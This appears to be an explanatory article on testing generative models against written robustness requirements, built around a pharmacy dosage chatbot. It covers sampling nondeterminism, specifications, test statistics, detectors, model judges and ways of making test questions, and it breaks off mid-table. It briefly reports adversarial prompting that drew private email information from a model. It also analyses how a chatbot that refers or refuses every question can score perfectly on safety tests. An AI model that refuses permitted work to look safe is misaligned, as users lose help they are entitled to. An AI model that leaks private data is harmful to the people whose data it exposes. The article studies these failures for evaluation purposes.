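# Testing generative models against stated robustness requirements: test sets, metrics and validation

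## Generative models, robustness and what a test has to show

Robustness testing of a generative model means deliberately changing its inputs or working conditions and checking whether its behaviour stays acceptable. A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new content, rather than picking a label from a fixed list as a classifier does. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2025) groups the models that work from a written request by whether they produce text, images, music, video, human motion or 3D objects.

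A robustness specification is a written requirement on how a system must behave when conditions change. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) show what one might contain, using the example of a pharmacy chatbot that advises on over-the-counter medicines. The chatbot has to cope with paraphrases and typos, patients who leave out part of their history, and questions about drugs that do not exist. Of the more than 50 biomedical models that Xian and colleagues examined, about 31% had no robustness assessment.

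### How a model draws its answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole step on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-service agent that has four candidate tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

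| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask to clarify | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

At temperature 1, given the same request each time, the agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and does something else in the other 36. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single draw near the start can change the rest of the answer. In many image generators, the variation comes from a random starting signal instead. A diffusion model removes noise from this signal step by step, so a new signal gives a new picture.

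As the temperature approaches zero, sampling reduces to always taking the token with the highest score, but in practice repeated runs often still produce different text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

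The outputs vary because computers round when they add fractions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. That order depends partly on how many requests the server is handling at once, and so on what other customers are doing. The effect is usually invisible, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher. After He's team switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines can be slower. In a separate trial, the best deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

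Server load is not the only reason a model's answer to the same request can change. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes experiments that sent each request alone, to rule out effects from grouping, and traced changed answers to the server's reuse of stored computation from earlier prompts. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its settings and the software that runs it, and a record of the model's name alone is incomplete.

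### Verification and validation

A test set is the collection of inputs that testers give the model. An oracle is the procedure that decides whether an output passes or fails. For free text, the oracle is often a second language model, called an automated judge. A metric is the rule that turns these decisions into a number, such as the share of outputs that passed.

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US standards agency for a standard on testing AI, distinguishes two aims of testing. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, summed up verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" Suppose the pharmacy's written requirement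 covers misspelt questions in English, and the chatbot meets it. If half the customers write in Spanish, the developer has verified the chatbot but still doesn't know whether it meets the pharmacy's needs.

Researchers who work on classifiers often use "verification" in a stricter sense. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), a specification is a condition on inputs paired with a condition on outputs. A verifier either proves that every permitted input gives a permitted output or returns a counterexample. NIST considers such proofs generally infeasible for large models and expects evaluations to yield tendencies and likelihoods. In practice, verifying a chatbot means collecting statistical evidence that it meets its specification.

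### The classical definition and why text breaks it

The strict sense comes with a precise definition of robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives it in full; in simplified notation, a classifier f is robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The bars measure distance, and ε is the largest change the definition allows. For images, researchers might let each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A change that small is hard to see, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat and its label should stay the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness within this limit necessary but not sufficient, since real images vary in many other ways. Different laboratories could at least measure this kind of robustness and compare their results.

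The definition works because a small distance guarantees an unchanged meaning. For text, the simplest distance is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. A user might ask the pharmacy chatbot, "Can I take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every 6 hours?" That adds up to 4 grams a day, the usual adult maximum.

| Changed question | Edits | Should the advice change? |
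|---|---|---|
| Can I take two 500 mg paracetmol tablets every 6 hours? | 1 | No |
| Can I take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every 3 hours? | 1 | Yes, the daily dose has doubled |
| I've got paracetamol 500s in. Is a couple of them four times a day alright, evenly spaced? | Dozens | No |

No value of ε sorts these questions correctly. With ε = 1, a chatbot that approves 4 grams a day must also approve 8 to meet the definition. An ε large enough to include the last question also includes nearly every other question of similar length.

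Image generators have the same problem with their inputs. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a finding by Chanakya and colleagues that changing one character can turn a word into another, so that the model draws a different object. They added a rule that an edit may not create a new English word. The rule would prevent changing "cat" to "car", but not changing a 6 to a 3.

One repair is to measure distance between meanings instead of characters, an approach Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied in *NLP Verification*. An embedding turns each sentence into a list of numbers, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings land near each other. A verifier can then check a ball around a sentence as it would around an image. However, almost none of the points in that ball correspond to any sentence, and shrinking it makes the proof easier but leaves even fewer sentences inside.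 The embedding can also place sentences with different meanings close together. When the language model Vicuna had to rephrase a user's question about whether the other party was human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the embedding of that sentence fell inside the ball, the proof would guarantee the wrong label for it. Casadio and colleagues got better results by drawing the region around real rewordings of a sentence, but the networks they verified were still classifiers, so the proof only had to show that the label stayed the same.

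A chatbot has no such label. "Yes, but no more than eight tablets in 24 hours" and "That's the adult maximum, so avoid cold remedies that also contain paracetamol" are both good replies to the original question, but they share almost no words. A test for f(x′) = f(x) would fail a model that gave one reply before the typo and the other after it. A model can fail the test even when x′ and x are the same prompt, because f(x) is now a probability distribution over texts and each run is one draw from it. A tester can sensibly require that a stated share of the draws be acceptable for each kind of change the specification allows.

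*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness specifically for language models. The definition combines the quality of the answers to the original and perturbed prompts with how close those answers are to each other, and it allows for cases where the right answer changes. This is nearer to what the pharmacy needs. However, the formula assumes a loss function, which assigns a number to how wrong each answer is, and finding that number is most of the work for dosage advice.

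Models can miss an edit that changes a prompt's meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six mid-2025 models a set of 50 programming problems and swapped one pivotal word at a time, such as "max" for "min". They ran the programs on the tests for the original problem, so a pass meant the model had ignored the swap. With the original function name left in the prompt, only 54% of the programs failed those tests. The share that adapted to the swap was probably lower still, since programs that were merely broken also failed. These models are well over a year old and the rate today may be different, but a test set made only of harmless typos would not detect the problem in any model.

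### Robustness beside accuracy, repeatability and safety

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses an international standard's definition of robustness, under which a robust system performs as well as before when circumstances vary. Accuracy is how close results are to the true or accepted values. A model can keep its average accuracy under a perturbation while many of its individual answers change, so some users may get wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly. *perturber* (2026) presents a tool for making harmless edits to test questions and reports such a case. An edit called "confusable words" left average accuracy almost unchanged on every model but changed around fifty answers on each, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

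Repeatability means that a model gives the same output whenever it receives an identical prompt. A chatbot running on He's deterministic software would always answer the same question with the same text, but it could still double the recommended dose when someone leaves a letter out of "paracetamol". Another chatbot might word its advice in 80 different ways, all of them safe, with or without the typo. The pharmacy should prefer the second chatbot, although the first is easier to debug.

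NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A chatbot that recommends 8 grams of paracetamol however the customer words the question has a stable level of performance but is dangerous. A model that refuses every request will never recommend an overdose but is useless, and Rando and colleagues point out that safety defences can score well this way. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the word "robust" means little until someone specifies robustness *of what* and *to what*. For the pharmacy, a first answer might be robustness of safe and usable dosage advice to misspelling and rewording.

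### Natural and adversarial changes

The changes a model should be robust to differ in origin. Natural perturbations arise in ordinary use, such as a customer's typos. Adversarial perturbations come from someone looking for an input that makes the model fail. The same missing letter can be either, depending on how it got into the test set. Which kind matters depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues note that deliberate attacks are a serious concern for self-driving cars but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist's forecasts. Xian and colleagues warn that even when a search for damaging edits stays within an edit-distance limit, the resulting inputs may still not resemble anything a patient would type.

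A separate choice is whether to claim robustness in the average case or the worst case. An average-case claim is about the typical result over many changes, and a worst-case claim is about the most damaging change that the specification allows. If 3 of 1,000 misspelt questions draw a dangerous answer, the chatbot is 99.7% robust on average but fails in the worst case. Either claim can be made about natural or adversarial changes, although people tend to pair natural changes with averages and adversarial ones with the worst case. For example, the paracetamol question has 56 characters, so a tester can look for the worst case by running all 55 swaps of neighbouring characters. (One of these swaps changes the dose, from 500 mg to 050 mg.) Each version still needs many runs, because a dangerous answer that appears once in 200 runs will probably not appear in the first. No complete list of changes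 exists for free-text attacks. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always leave the attacker's choice of prompt unlimited. If a search then finds no failure, a better search might still find one.

### From requirement to conclusion

A robustness test depends on its requirement, inputs, oracle, metric, sample size and interpretation, and a fault in any one of them invalidates the conclusion. The pharmacy might require its chatbot to be "robust to typos" without specifying whether wrong digits count as typos. The inputs might include misspelt drug names but no reworded questions. An oracle that passes every reply containing "ask your pharmacist" will pass dangerous ones, and a metric that averages over all questions can hide failures on the three that could kill someone. Sample size matters because a chatbot that fails 3% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of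 completing 100 independent runs without a failure. Finally, the developer can misinterpret a sound result by assuming that what was measured for one model version on one server also holds for whatever system the pharmacy runs later.

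## Writing a robustness requirement that can be tested

Two testers can read "robust to typos" differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot. To make such phrases precise, Tamponi and colleagues build on an account by the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between four things. A target should stay stable while a modifier changes. A domain limits the changes to the modifier, and a tolerance limits how far the target may move. For the pharmacy chatbot, the target is dosage advice and the modifier is the wording of the question. The domain might be small typos and faithful rewordings, and the tolerance might be one bad answer in a hundred.

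Stating the target ("robustness of what") includes deciding which errors matter most. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through. Some false alarms are likewise acceptable from a shop's theft detector if it catches most thieves. For both systems, a perturbation that causes more missed detections is more serious than one that causes more false alarms.

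The changes a model must be robust to depend on the setting. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images, one for kidney cancer in tissue slides and the other for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Both studies compared the same accuracy score before and after a change. The kidney study used six kinds of deliberate attack, while the tuberculosis study took a network trained on Chinese X-rays and tested it on American ones, so either network could pass its own test and fail the other's.

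A tolerance needs a baseline, which is normally the system's performance under standard conditions. The pharmacy can limit either the failure rate itself or its rise above the baseline, and the two limits detect different problems. A chatbot that fails on 0.2% of clean questions and 0.9% of misspelt ones stays under a 1% limit on the failure rate, although typos more than quadruple that rate. A chatbot that fails on 10% of both would pass any limit on the rise, although it is unfit for use.

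These parts describe how the chatbot must behave. Testers see only a sample of that behaviour, so the requirement must also specify how confident they need to be before they pass the chatbot.

### The general form

For a model that samples its answers, the requirement takes this form:

Pr[A(x, y) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is a question drawn from a stated collection, t is an allowed change drawn at random, and y is the model's sampled answer to the changed question t(x). The oracle A returns 1 for a pass, and δ is the failure limit. The oracle checks the answer against the original question x, because a customer who misspells "paracetamol" needs the same advice as one who spells it correctly. If the change alters the meaning, as when "every 6 hours" becomes "every 3 hours", the oracle has to check the answer against t(x) instead.

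The probability covers three draws: the question, the change and the answer. Replacing a draw with "for every" makes the requirement stricter.

| Form, with δ = 1% | A chatbot that fails it but meets the form above |
|---|---|
| On average over questions, changes and answers, 99% pass | – |
| For every question, 99% pass on average over changes and answers | Fails always on 1 question out of 200 |
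| For every question and every change, 99% of answers pass | Fails always on 1 change out of 100 for each question |
| For every question and every change, all possible answers pass | Fails once in 1,000 answers |

A plain language model cannot meet a requirement of the last form. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary can, in principle, produce any text.

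"For every" requirements also have a logical problem, which Hornischer (2026) illustrates with handwritten digits in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. Suppose that whenever a classifier labels a picture as a 2, it must also label every sufficiently similar picture as a 2. The rule then applies to those pictures too, and to the ones similar to them. If small steps through realistic pictures lead from a 2 to a 7, a classifier that labels the 2 correctly must also label the 7 as a 2. If such steps connect all the pictures, the classifier can obey the rule only by labelling all of them as 2s or none of them.

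Rewordings can form the same kind of chain. "Two tablets" is close to "a couple of tablets", which is close to "a few", which is close to "several". If a chatbot must treat close rewordings alike and it approves two tablets, it ends up approving several. This happens because each reworded question becomes the starting point for another rewording. A requirement can prevent this by listing the original questions and allowing changes only to those, but it then covers only the listed questions.

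Hornischer considers letting the permitted distance shrink for inputs near a decision boundary. That avoids the chain but is too lenient, since almost any neural classifier then counts as robust. A third option falls between the two and requires most similar inputs to keep the behaviour, with nearer inputs weighted more heavily. Hornischer calls this probabilistic version promising but leaves open whether it is fully satisfactory. It also suits language models. For example, an answer about Paris robustly mentions the city if, for that prompt, the probability of a mention exceeds a chosen threshold.

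*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also gives practical reasons for the probabilistic form. It is difficult to prove anything about such a large model, some companies keep their models' parameters private, and the paper considers failures inevitable when the range of possible prompts is so wide. It instead offers a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts. The user draws a graph whose nodes hold concepts or questions and whose edges join related ones. The program then picks part of the graph at random and fits it into a sentence template. Each draw is independent, as the usual confidence calculations require.

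Using such a program, Chaudhary and colleagues found, at 95% confidence, that the small open model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. That figure applies to the distribution of adversarial prompts they described, and a different distribution would give a different figure. The set of prompts and the probability of drawing each are therefore part of the requirement, and if a developer changes either after the test, the result does not apply to the new requirement.

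A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can get a stronger guarantee about a single prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates a lower and an upper bound on the total probability that the answer passes. If the lower bound reaches a chosen threshold, the prompt is safe, and if the upper bound is below it, the prompt is risky. Otherwise the result is undecided until further calculation narrows the gap. The bounds account for rare bad answers that a few hundred samples would probably miss, but they apply only to one exact wording. To cover many prompts, Chaudhary and colleagues combined this method with random draws from their prompt distribution.

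### Scenarios without pass marks

Few developers of biomedical models test against a requirement this explicit. In the survey by Xian and colleagues, the most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, which 33.3% of all the models had. Only 9.8% had been evaluated on data from external sites, and 5.9% on shifted data. Consistent scores are weak evidence because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. If editors had proofread three collections of exam questions, for example, a chatbot could score 95% on all three without being tested on typos.

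Xian and colleagues want each task to have its own specification, and they contrast two ways of writing one. A threat-based specification sets a distance limit, such as a number of character edits to a health record, and testers look for failures within that limit. A priority-based specification lists what is likely to go wrong in use, such as a misspelt drug name or a common scanner fault. The priority-based approach comes from software engineering, where testers with limited time run the most important cases first. The two approaches overlap, since many real typos fall within a small edit distance.

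Xian and colleagues prefer priorities because they consider them more realistic, but the distance limit has the advantage of defining a complete set of changes. A list of priorities contains only the problems its writers thought of, so the pharmacy would need to update it from customers' complaints and logged questions.

They wrote two example specifications. One, for a pharmacy chatbot, covers conversations of up to 12 turns, dosage limits, drug interactions, stock availability, and "paraphrases and typos in the instruction prompt". The other, for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans, covers up to 15 turns and five images, scanners from the top four vendors, and common imaging faults.

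Both examples state that the system "has been extensively tested for robustness" under these scenarios, but neither sets a pass mark. A chatbot that failed half of its typo tests would still fit the description, which requires only that it was tested. Xian and colleagues say that each line can become a small number of quantitative tests, but they leave that step, which involves most of the difficult decisions, to whoever adopts the specification.

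### A clause for the pharmacy chatbot

The line on paraphrases and typos might become the following clause:

> The developer draws questions at random from the pharmacy's list of 400 adult dosage questions, in proportion to how often customers ask them, and changes each question once. The change is either a typo of one or two letters, or a rewording that two pharmacists agree has the same meaning. A typo may not alter a number or a unit, or turn one medicine's name into another's. The chatbot runs with the settings and software that customers will use. Its answer is acceptable if it matches the pharmacy's reference sheet on dose, interval and daily maximum, and includes every warning that the sheet marks as essential. A referral to the pharmacist is acceptable only where the sheet allows one. The test must show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of answers are unacceptable, for typos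 and for rewordings separately.

The 95% confidence level means that a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. Meeting it takes about 300 answers without a failure for each kind of change. The clause should also limit retests, because a chatbot that fails too often will eventually pass by luck if it gets enough attempts.

The reference sheet, unlike the rest of the clause, tells testers how to check whether an answer is safe. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish a description of what a task should achieve from a description of how to check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can put a proposed solution back into the equation. "Give safe dosage advice" describes only the aim, so without the sheet each tester would have to decide what counts as safe.

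Every choice in the clause leaves something out:

| Choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| 400 adult dosage questions | Children's doses, new products, conversations of several turns |
| Weighting by how often customers ask | Rare questions, which can fail every time without breaking the limit |
| No typos in numbers | Real slips, such as 5000 mg for 500 mg |
| Rewordings that two pharmacists accept | Ambiguous questions, on which pharmacists disagree |
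| One change per question | A reworded question that also contains typos |
| Agreement with a reference sheet | Correct advice in wording that a customer misreads |
| A single 1% limit | The difference between a missing warning and a double dose |

Some of these gaps call for further clauses. A mistyped number changes the meaning, so the pharmacy might require the chatbot to query any dose that no product contains. The single limit is harder to defend. If customers ask 2,000 questions a day, a 1% failure rate allows 20 unacceptable answers daily, all of which could be overdoses. The pharmacy could set a much lower limit for answers that exceed the maximum dose, but this would require a much larger test.

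Medicine labels provide a precedent for such a clause. The US drug regulator, the FDA, sometimes requires companies to study whether shoppers understand a proposed label, and its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives recommendations for those studies. The company chooses its most important messages in advance, such as the dose, and sets a target for each based on its clinical significance. The study succeeds only if the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is above the target. Suppose the target is 90%, and 455 of 500 people, or 91%, answer correctly. The study fails because the interval reaches down to about 88%. This rule is stricter than the pharmacy's clause because it leaves a 2.5% chance of a wrongful pass instead of 5%.

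The FDA also wants enough participants with low literacy to assess them as a group. The pharmacy has a similar reason to look beyond its average result. Some customers make more typos than others, so a chatbot that fails mainly on heavily misspelt questions will repeatedly fail the same people. The clause's two-letter limit excludes many of their questions.

### When a refusal counts as a pass

A clause on refusals has to distinguish correct refusals from those that let a model pass a safety test without helping anyone. In the pharmacy example by Xian and colleagues, the chatbot may refuse if a patient won't give enough information, and it must refuse requests for prescription drugs.

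Suppose that a test has 1,000 changed questions. The reference sheet calls for an answer to 900 of them and a referral for the other 100, perhaps because the customer also takes a blood thinner. One chatbot answers everything, getting the 900 right and the 100 wrong. Another refers every customer to the pharmacist. A third answers 895 questions correctly and refers the remaining 105, five of them needlessly. Their failure rates depend on how the oracle treats referrals:

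| Rule for referrals | Answers everything | Refers everything | Refers 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a pass | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Always a failure | 10% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Left out of the count | 10% | No result | 0% |
| The sheet decides | 10% | 90% | 0.5% |

The first rule gives a perfect score to a chatbot that never helps. The second ranks the reckless chatbot above the careful one. Leaving referrals out would give a score of 0% to a chatbot that answered one easy question and referred the other 999. Only the last rule separates all three chatbots sensibly, and it requires the pharmacists to mark each question in advance as one to answer, one to refer, or one where either will do.

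Even so, a needless referral counts as much as an overdose under this rule, so the pharmacy may want separate limits for the two. It should also compare referral rates before and after the change. A chatbot that refers 2% of customers who spell well and 20% of those who don't may never give dangerous advice, but it is much less useful to customers who make typos.

### Specifications alongside test sets

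The clause still depends on a fixed list of questions and prepared answers. *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) argues that such lists are not enough for tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines what the output should contain.

The usual metrics for translation combine fluency and accuracy in one score, which can stay high when a single crucial word is wrong. These scores became less useful for finding errors as models became more fluent. Prepared test cases have other weaknesses. Many outputs can be equally good, and serious errors depend heavily on context and are so rare that finding them takes vast amounts of text. A new version of the model may also make errors that the old tests weren't written to catch.

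Raunak and colleagues therefore propose writing rules that a program can check on any input, without a reference answer. They built such programs, called detectors, for seven rules about translation. One rule requires physical units and currencies to keep their meaning. Its detector caught a system that had translated "stay 6 feet apart" into German as 6 metres, more than three times the distance. Such errors were rare, but they occurred across leading translation systems, and the usual metrics had missed them.

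The argument is strongest on rare errors. A mistake that occurs once in 50,000 sentences will probably not appear in a hand-made set of 1,000, but a detector can check millions. The fact that different outputs can be equally good is more a problem for reference answers than for test sets, because a detector also needs inputs to run on. Ordinary traffic may contain few of the changes that a robustness requirement names, so somebody still has to construct them. The title is therefore right to propose detectors "in addition to" test sets.

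The pharmacy could build a detector that multiplies the tablet strength by the number of tablets per dose and the number of doses per day, and flags any paracetamol advice above 4 grams a day. It would work on questions that no pharmacist had prepared an answer for, but it would miss advice that doesn't state all three numbers, such as "take a couple whenever it hurts".

Raunak and colleagues accept such misses because they want detectors with very high precision, meaning that nearly every flag is a real violation. They acknowledge that this lowers recall, the share of violations that the detector finds. High precision suits a developer looking for faults to fix, but showing compliance depends on recall. Suppose a detector with no false alarms flags 0.5% of answers, which seems to satisfy the 1% limit. If its recall is 40%, the true failure rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25%, and the chatbot fails.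 The detector's count can prove that a chatbot breaks the limit, but to show that a chatbot meets it, people also have to grade a random sample of the unflagged answers.

### Requirements that resist exact wording

Suppose the pharmacy also wants its chatbot to keep a "helpful tone" when customers write badly. A detector could flag insults, or remarks about the customer's spelling, with high precision. Raunak and colleagues suggest a similar detector for toxic text, and they expect finer rules to recover some of the recall this loses. However, a list of faults can't fully define a helpful tone, because a reply can avoid every fault on the list and still be cold or evasive.

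Another approach keeps the broad wording and uses language models to interpret it. In *SpecEval* (2025), one model reads each statement in a developer's published rules and writes prompts to test it. The model under test answers them, and a third model, the judge, decides whether each answer complies. People review a small part of the test cases. This method can test statements that no simple detector could check, but the meaning of the requirement depends on the judge.

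Model judges can interpret the same rule differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's written rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, and few from oversight. In one case, o3 judged that an educational response broke the rules because it lacked a financial disclaimer. Newer judges may make fewer mistakes, but they can still disagree about an ambiguous rule. A pharmacy that relies on such a judge should put examples of good and bad tone in the specification.

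*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners, found that people's standards also change as they grade outputs. Most of the participants were checking a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Two started with a rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to relax it to most items. Others added rules when they met faults they hadn't foreseen. The study calls this criteria drift. Participants needed to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by. A tone requirement will probably drift more, because "helpful tone" is much less precise than "proper noun".

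This is a serious objection to writing the whole specification first. Revising it during the test is also risky, because graders may adjust their standard to whatever the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and asks how much of the change was a response to those particular outputs. The pharmacy can revise its criteria during a pilot, preferably on replies from several chatbots, and then finalize them before the real test. The FDA recommends a similar order for medicine labels, with pilot studies to refine the label and questionnaire before the main study.

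The label studies also suggest a way to specify tone, because they measure whether people understand the label without trying to define clear writing. The pharmacy could show five customers two replies, one to the original question and one to its misspelt version, without revealing which is which. The clause might then require that, for at least 95% of questions, most of the panel finds the reply to the misspelt version no less helpful than the other. This can be tested, and the panel only has to compare replies, which people may find easier than scoring tone on a scale. However, two equally curt replies would pass, so the panel also has to judge whether the original reply was helpful. Customers may also like a warm, confident reply that gives the wrong dose, so the tone clause can only supplement the dosage clause.

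## Building test inputs that match the requirement

The pharmacy's clause allows two kinds of change to a question, small typos and faithful rewordings. Each change made for the test set should be a meaning-preserving perturbation, one that leaves the same answers acceptable. Suppose a customer asks, "I've had seven 500 mg paracetamol tablets since this morning. Can I take 2 more tonight?" That would make nine tablets, one over the usual daily maximum, so the right answer is no.

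| Changed question | What changed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| I've had seven 500 mg paracetmol tablets since this morning. Can I take 2 more tonight? | A letter is missing | No |
| I've had seven 500 mg paracetamol tablets since this morning. Can I take 1 more tonight? | The customer hit the next key | Yes, if the last dose was at least four hours ago |
| Is it OK to take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets tonight? | The rewording leaves out the seven tablets | Yes, within the usual limits |

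An oracle that expects "no" each time would fail two of the three correct answers and pass a chatbot that says "no" to everything. The clause forbids typos in numbers, which excludes the second version, but a program that protects only digits could still drop a letter from "seven" and produce "I've had even 500 mg paracetamol tablets".

Such mistakes add directly to the measured failure rate. If 1% of the changed questions have a new right answer that nobody noticed, a chatbot that answers every question correctly will still appear to fail on 1% of them, which is enough to break the pharmacy's limit.

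### Five sources of test questions

The pharmacy's chat logs show what customers type, with typos, abbreviations and missing details in their natural proportions. But they contain few examples of rare dangers and none of a product that goes on sale next month. A logged question also has no clean original, so a pharmacist has to work out what the customer meant, and a wrong guess produces a wrong reference answer. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 healthcare studies of language models, which found that only 5% used real data.

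Pharmacists can also write questions by hand. This suits rare but serious cases, and the reference answers are fairly reliable because the same person writes the questions and answers. However, the writers will miss some problems, and their questions probably won't include misspelled drug names. CheckList, a method from 2020, divides tests into three kinds. The first checks a basic ability, the second checks that an answer stays the same after a harmless change to the question, and the third checks that it changes in the expected direction after a meaningful one. CheckList's templates turn one sentence into many, but each question in which ibuprofen replaces paracetamol needs a new reference answer.

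Rule-based edits take little compute and are repeatable. Given the same text, settings and random seed, those in *perturber* always produce the same result. The tool offers 68 edits in 11 families, partly because two studies that both report results for "typos" may have made different edits. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, put typos into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question, while the pharmacy allows one or two wrong letters in total. Even with fixed rules, scores can vary slightly with the random seed. When Kodavali and Singh regenerated their test sets with three seeds, scores on one benchmark had a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1 point.

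Some rule-based edits that look harmless can change a dose. One edit in *perturber* turns 1000 into 1,000, which a reader in much of Europe could read as 1. An automated judge rated formatting edits as preserving the meaning every time, but word-level edits only 74% of the time. The check used only six input texts, so it helps identify which edits need review but doesn't give reliable rates.

Language models can write paraphrases with new vocabulary and sentence structure that no simple rule would produce. But they tend to write tidier sentences than a customer in pain would, and they can drop or add facts.

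A guided search uses the chatbot's answers to choose the next change to a question, and keeps the changes that cause failures. Alkaeed and colleagues describe one such program, which ranks the words in a text by importance and replaces them with synonyms. A guided search can find failures that random edits would miss, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because it selects the questions that caused failures.

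A search also selects questions whose meaning has changed. People judged that about 3% of the synonym program's texts had a new meaning. Suppose a search tries 10,000 changed questions and 300 of them have a new right answer. If the chatbot answers those 300 correctly and gets 1% of the rest wrong, the search reports 300 false failures and 97 real ones. Someone therefore has to read every failure a search finds.

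### Checking that a rewording keeps its meaning

Alkaeed and colleagues show how much checking test questions need when a model rewords them. They took 200 medical exam questions and had GPT-4o-mini reword each in ten ways, such as replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They told the model not to change numbers, units, negation, timing, medicines or doses, and to leave the question as it was if it could not make a change safely.

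The researchers did not rely on embeddings to check the results, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score. They used natural language inference models, which estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A rewording q′ of a question q passed if

P(q implies q′) ≥ 0.85 and P(q′ implies q) ≥ 0.85

and the probability of a contradiction was low in both directions. At least two of three models had to pass it.

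Checking whether each version implies the other exposes dropped facts. The question about seven tablets contains everything in the version that omits them, so it can imply the shorter version. The reverse check should fail, because nothing in the shorter version implies that the customer has already had seven tablets.

Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed this filter. A clinician then rejected 15 of those, or 0.8%, which is close to the pharmacy's whole failure limit. The pharmacy therefore needs more than an automatic filter, and its clause rightly requires two pharmacists to agree on each rewording. The filter may also be too strict. The clinician reviewed only rewordings that passed it, so nobody knows how many of the other 224 were valid. If the filter mostly rejects unusual phrasing, the remaining questions are easier than the ones customers ask.

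Other researchers combine similar steps. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), one model must keep all numbers and names when it rewords a text, and a second model filters out rewordings that still change the meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a rule to discard rewordings too close to the original, then has a model check that both versions ask for the same information. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, agreement was 92–98%, depending on the dataset.

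In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), the researchers had a model return a list of its word substitutions along with the new text. Such a list would help a pharmacist review the changes, although the model might leave one out. A simple program can also compare the numbers, units and medicine names in the original and rewritten texts before a pharmacist reads them.

Some edits to test questions should change the right answer. Kodavali and Singh changed an instruction asking for "exactly two" responses to ask for four, and updated the checking program to match. The pharmacy could likewise keep the version with "1 more" and write a separate reference answer for it, so that a chatbot that always says "no" would fail.

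### Brittlebench

The largest of these experiments is by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They changed the questions in eight public benchmarks, which are test sets with known answers, and measured how much models' scores fell. Their changes form four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level edits | Typos, missing function words, split or merged words, extra spaces |
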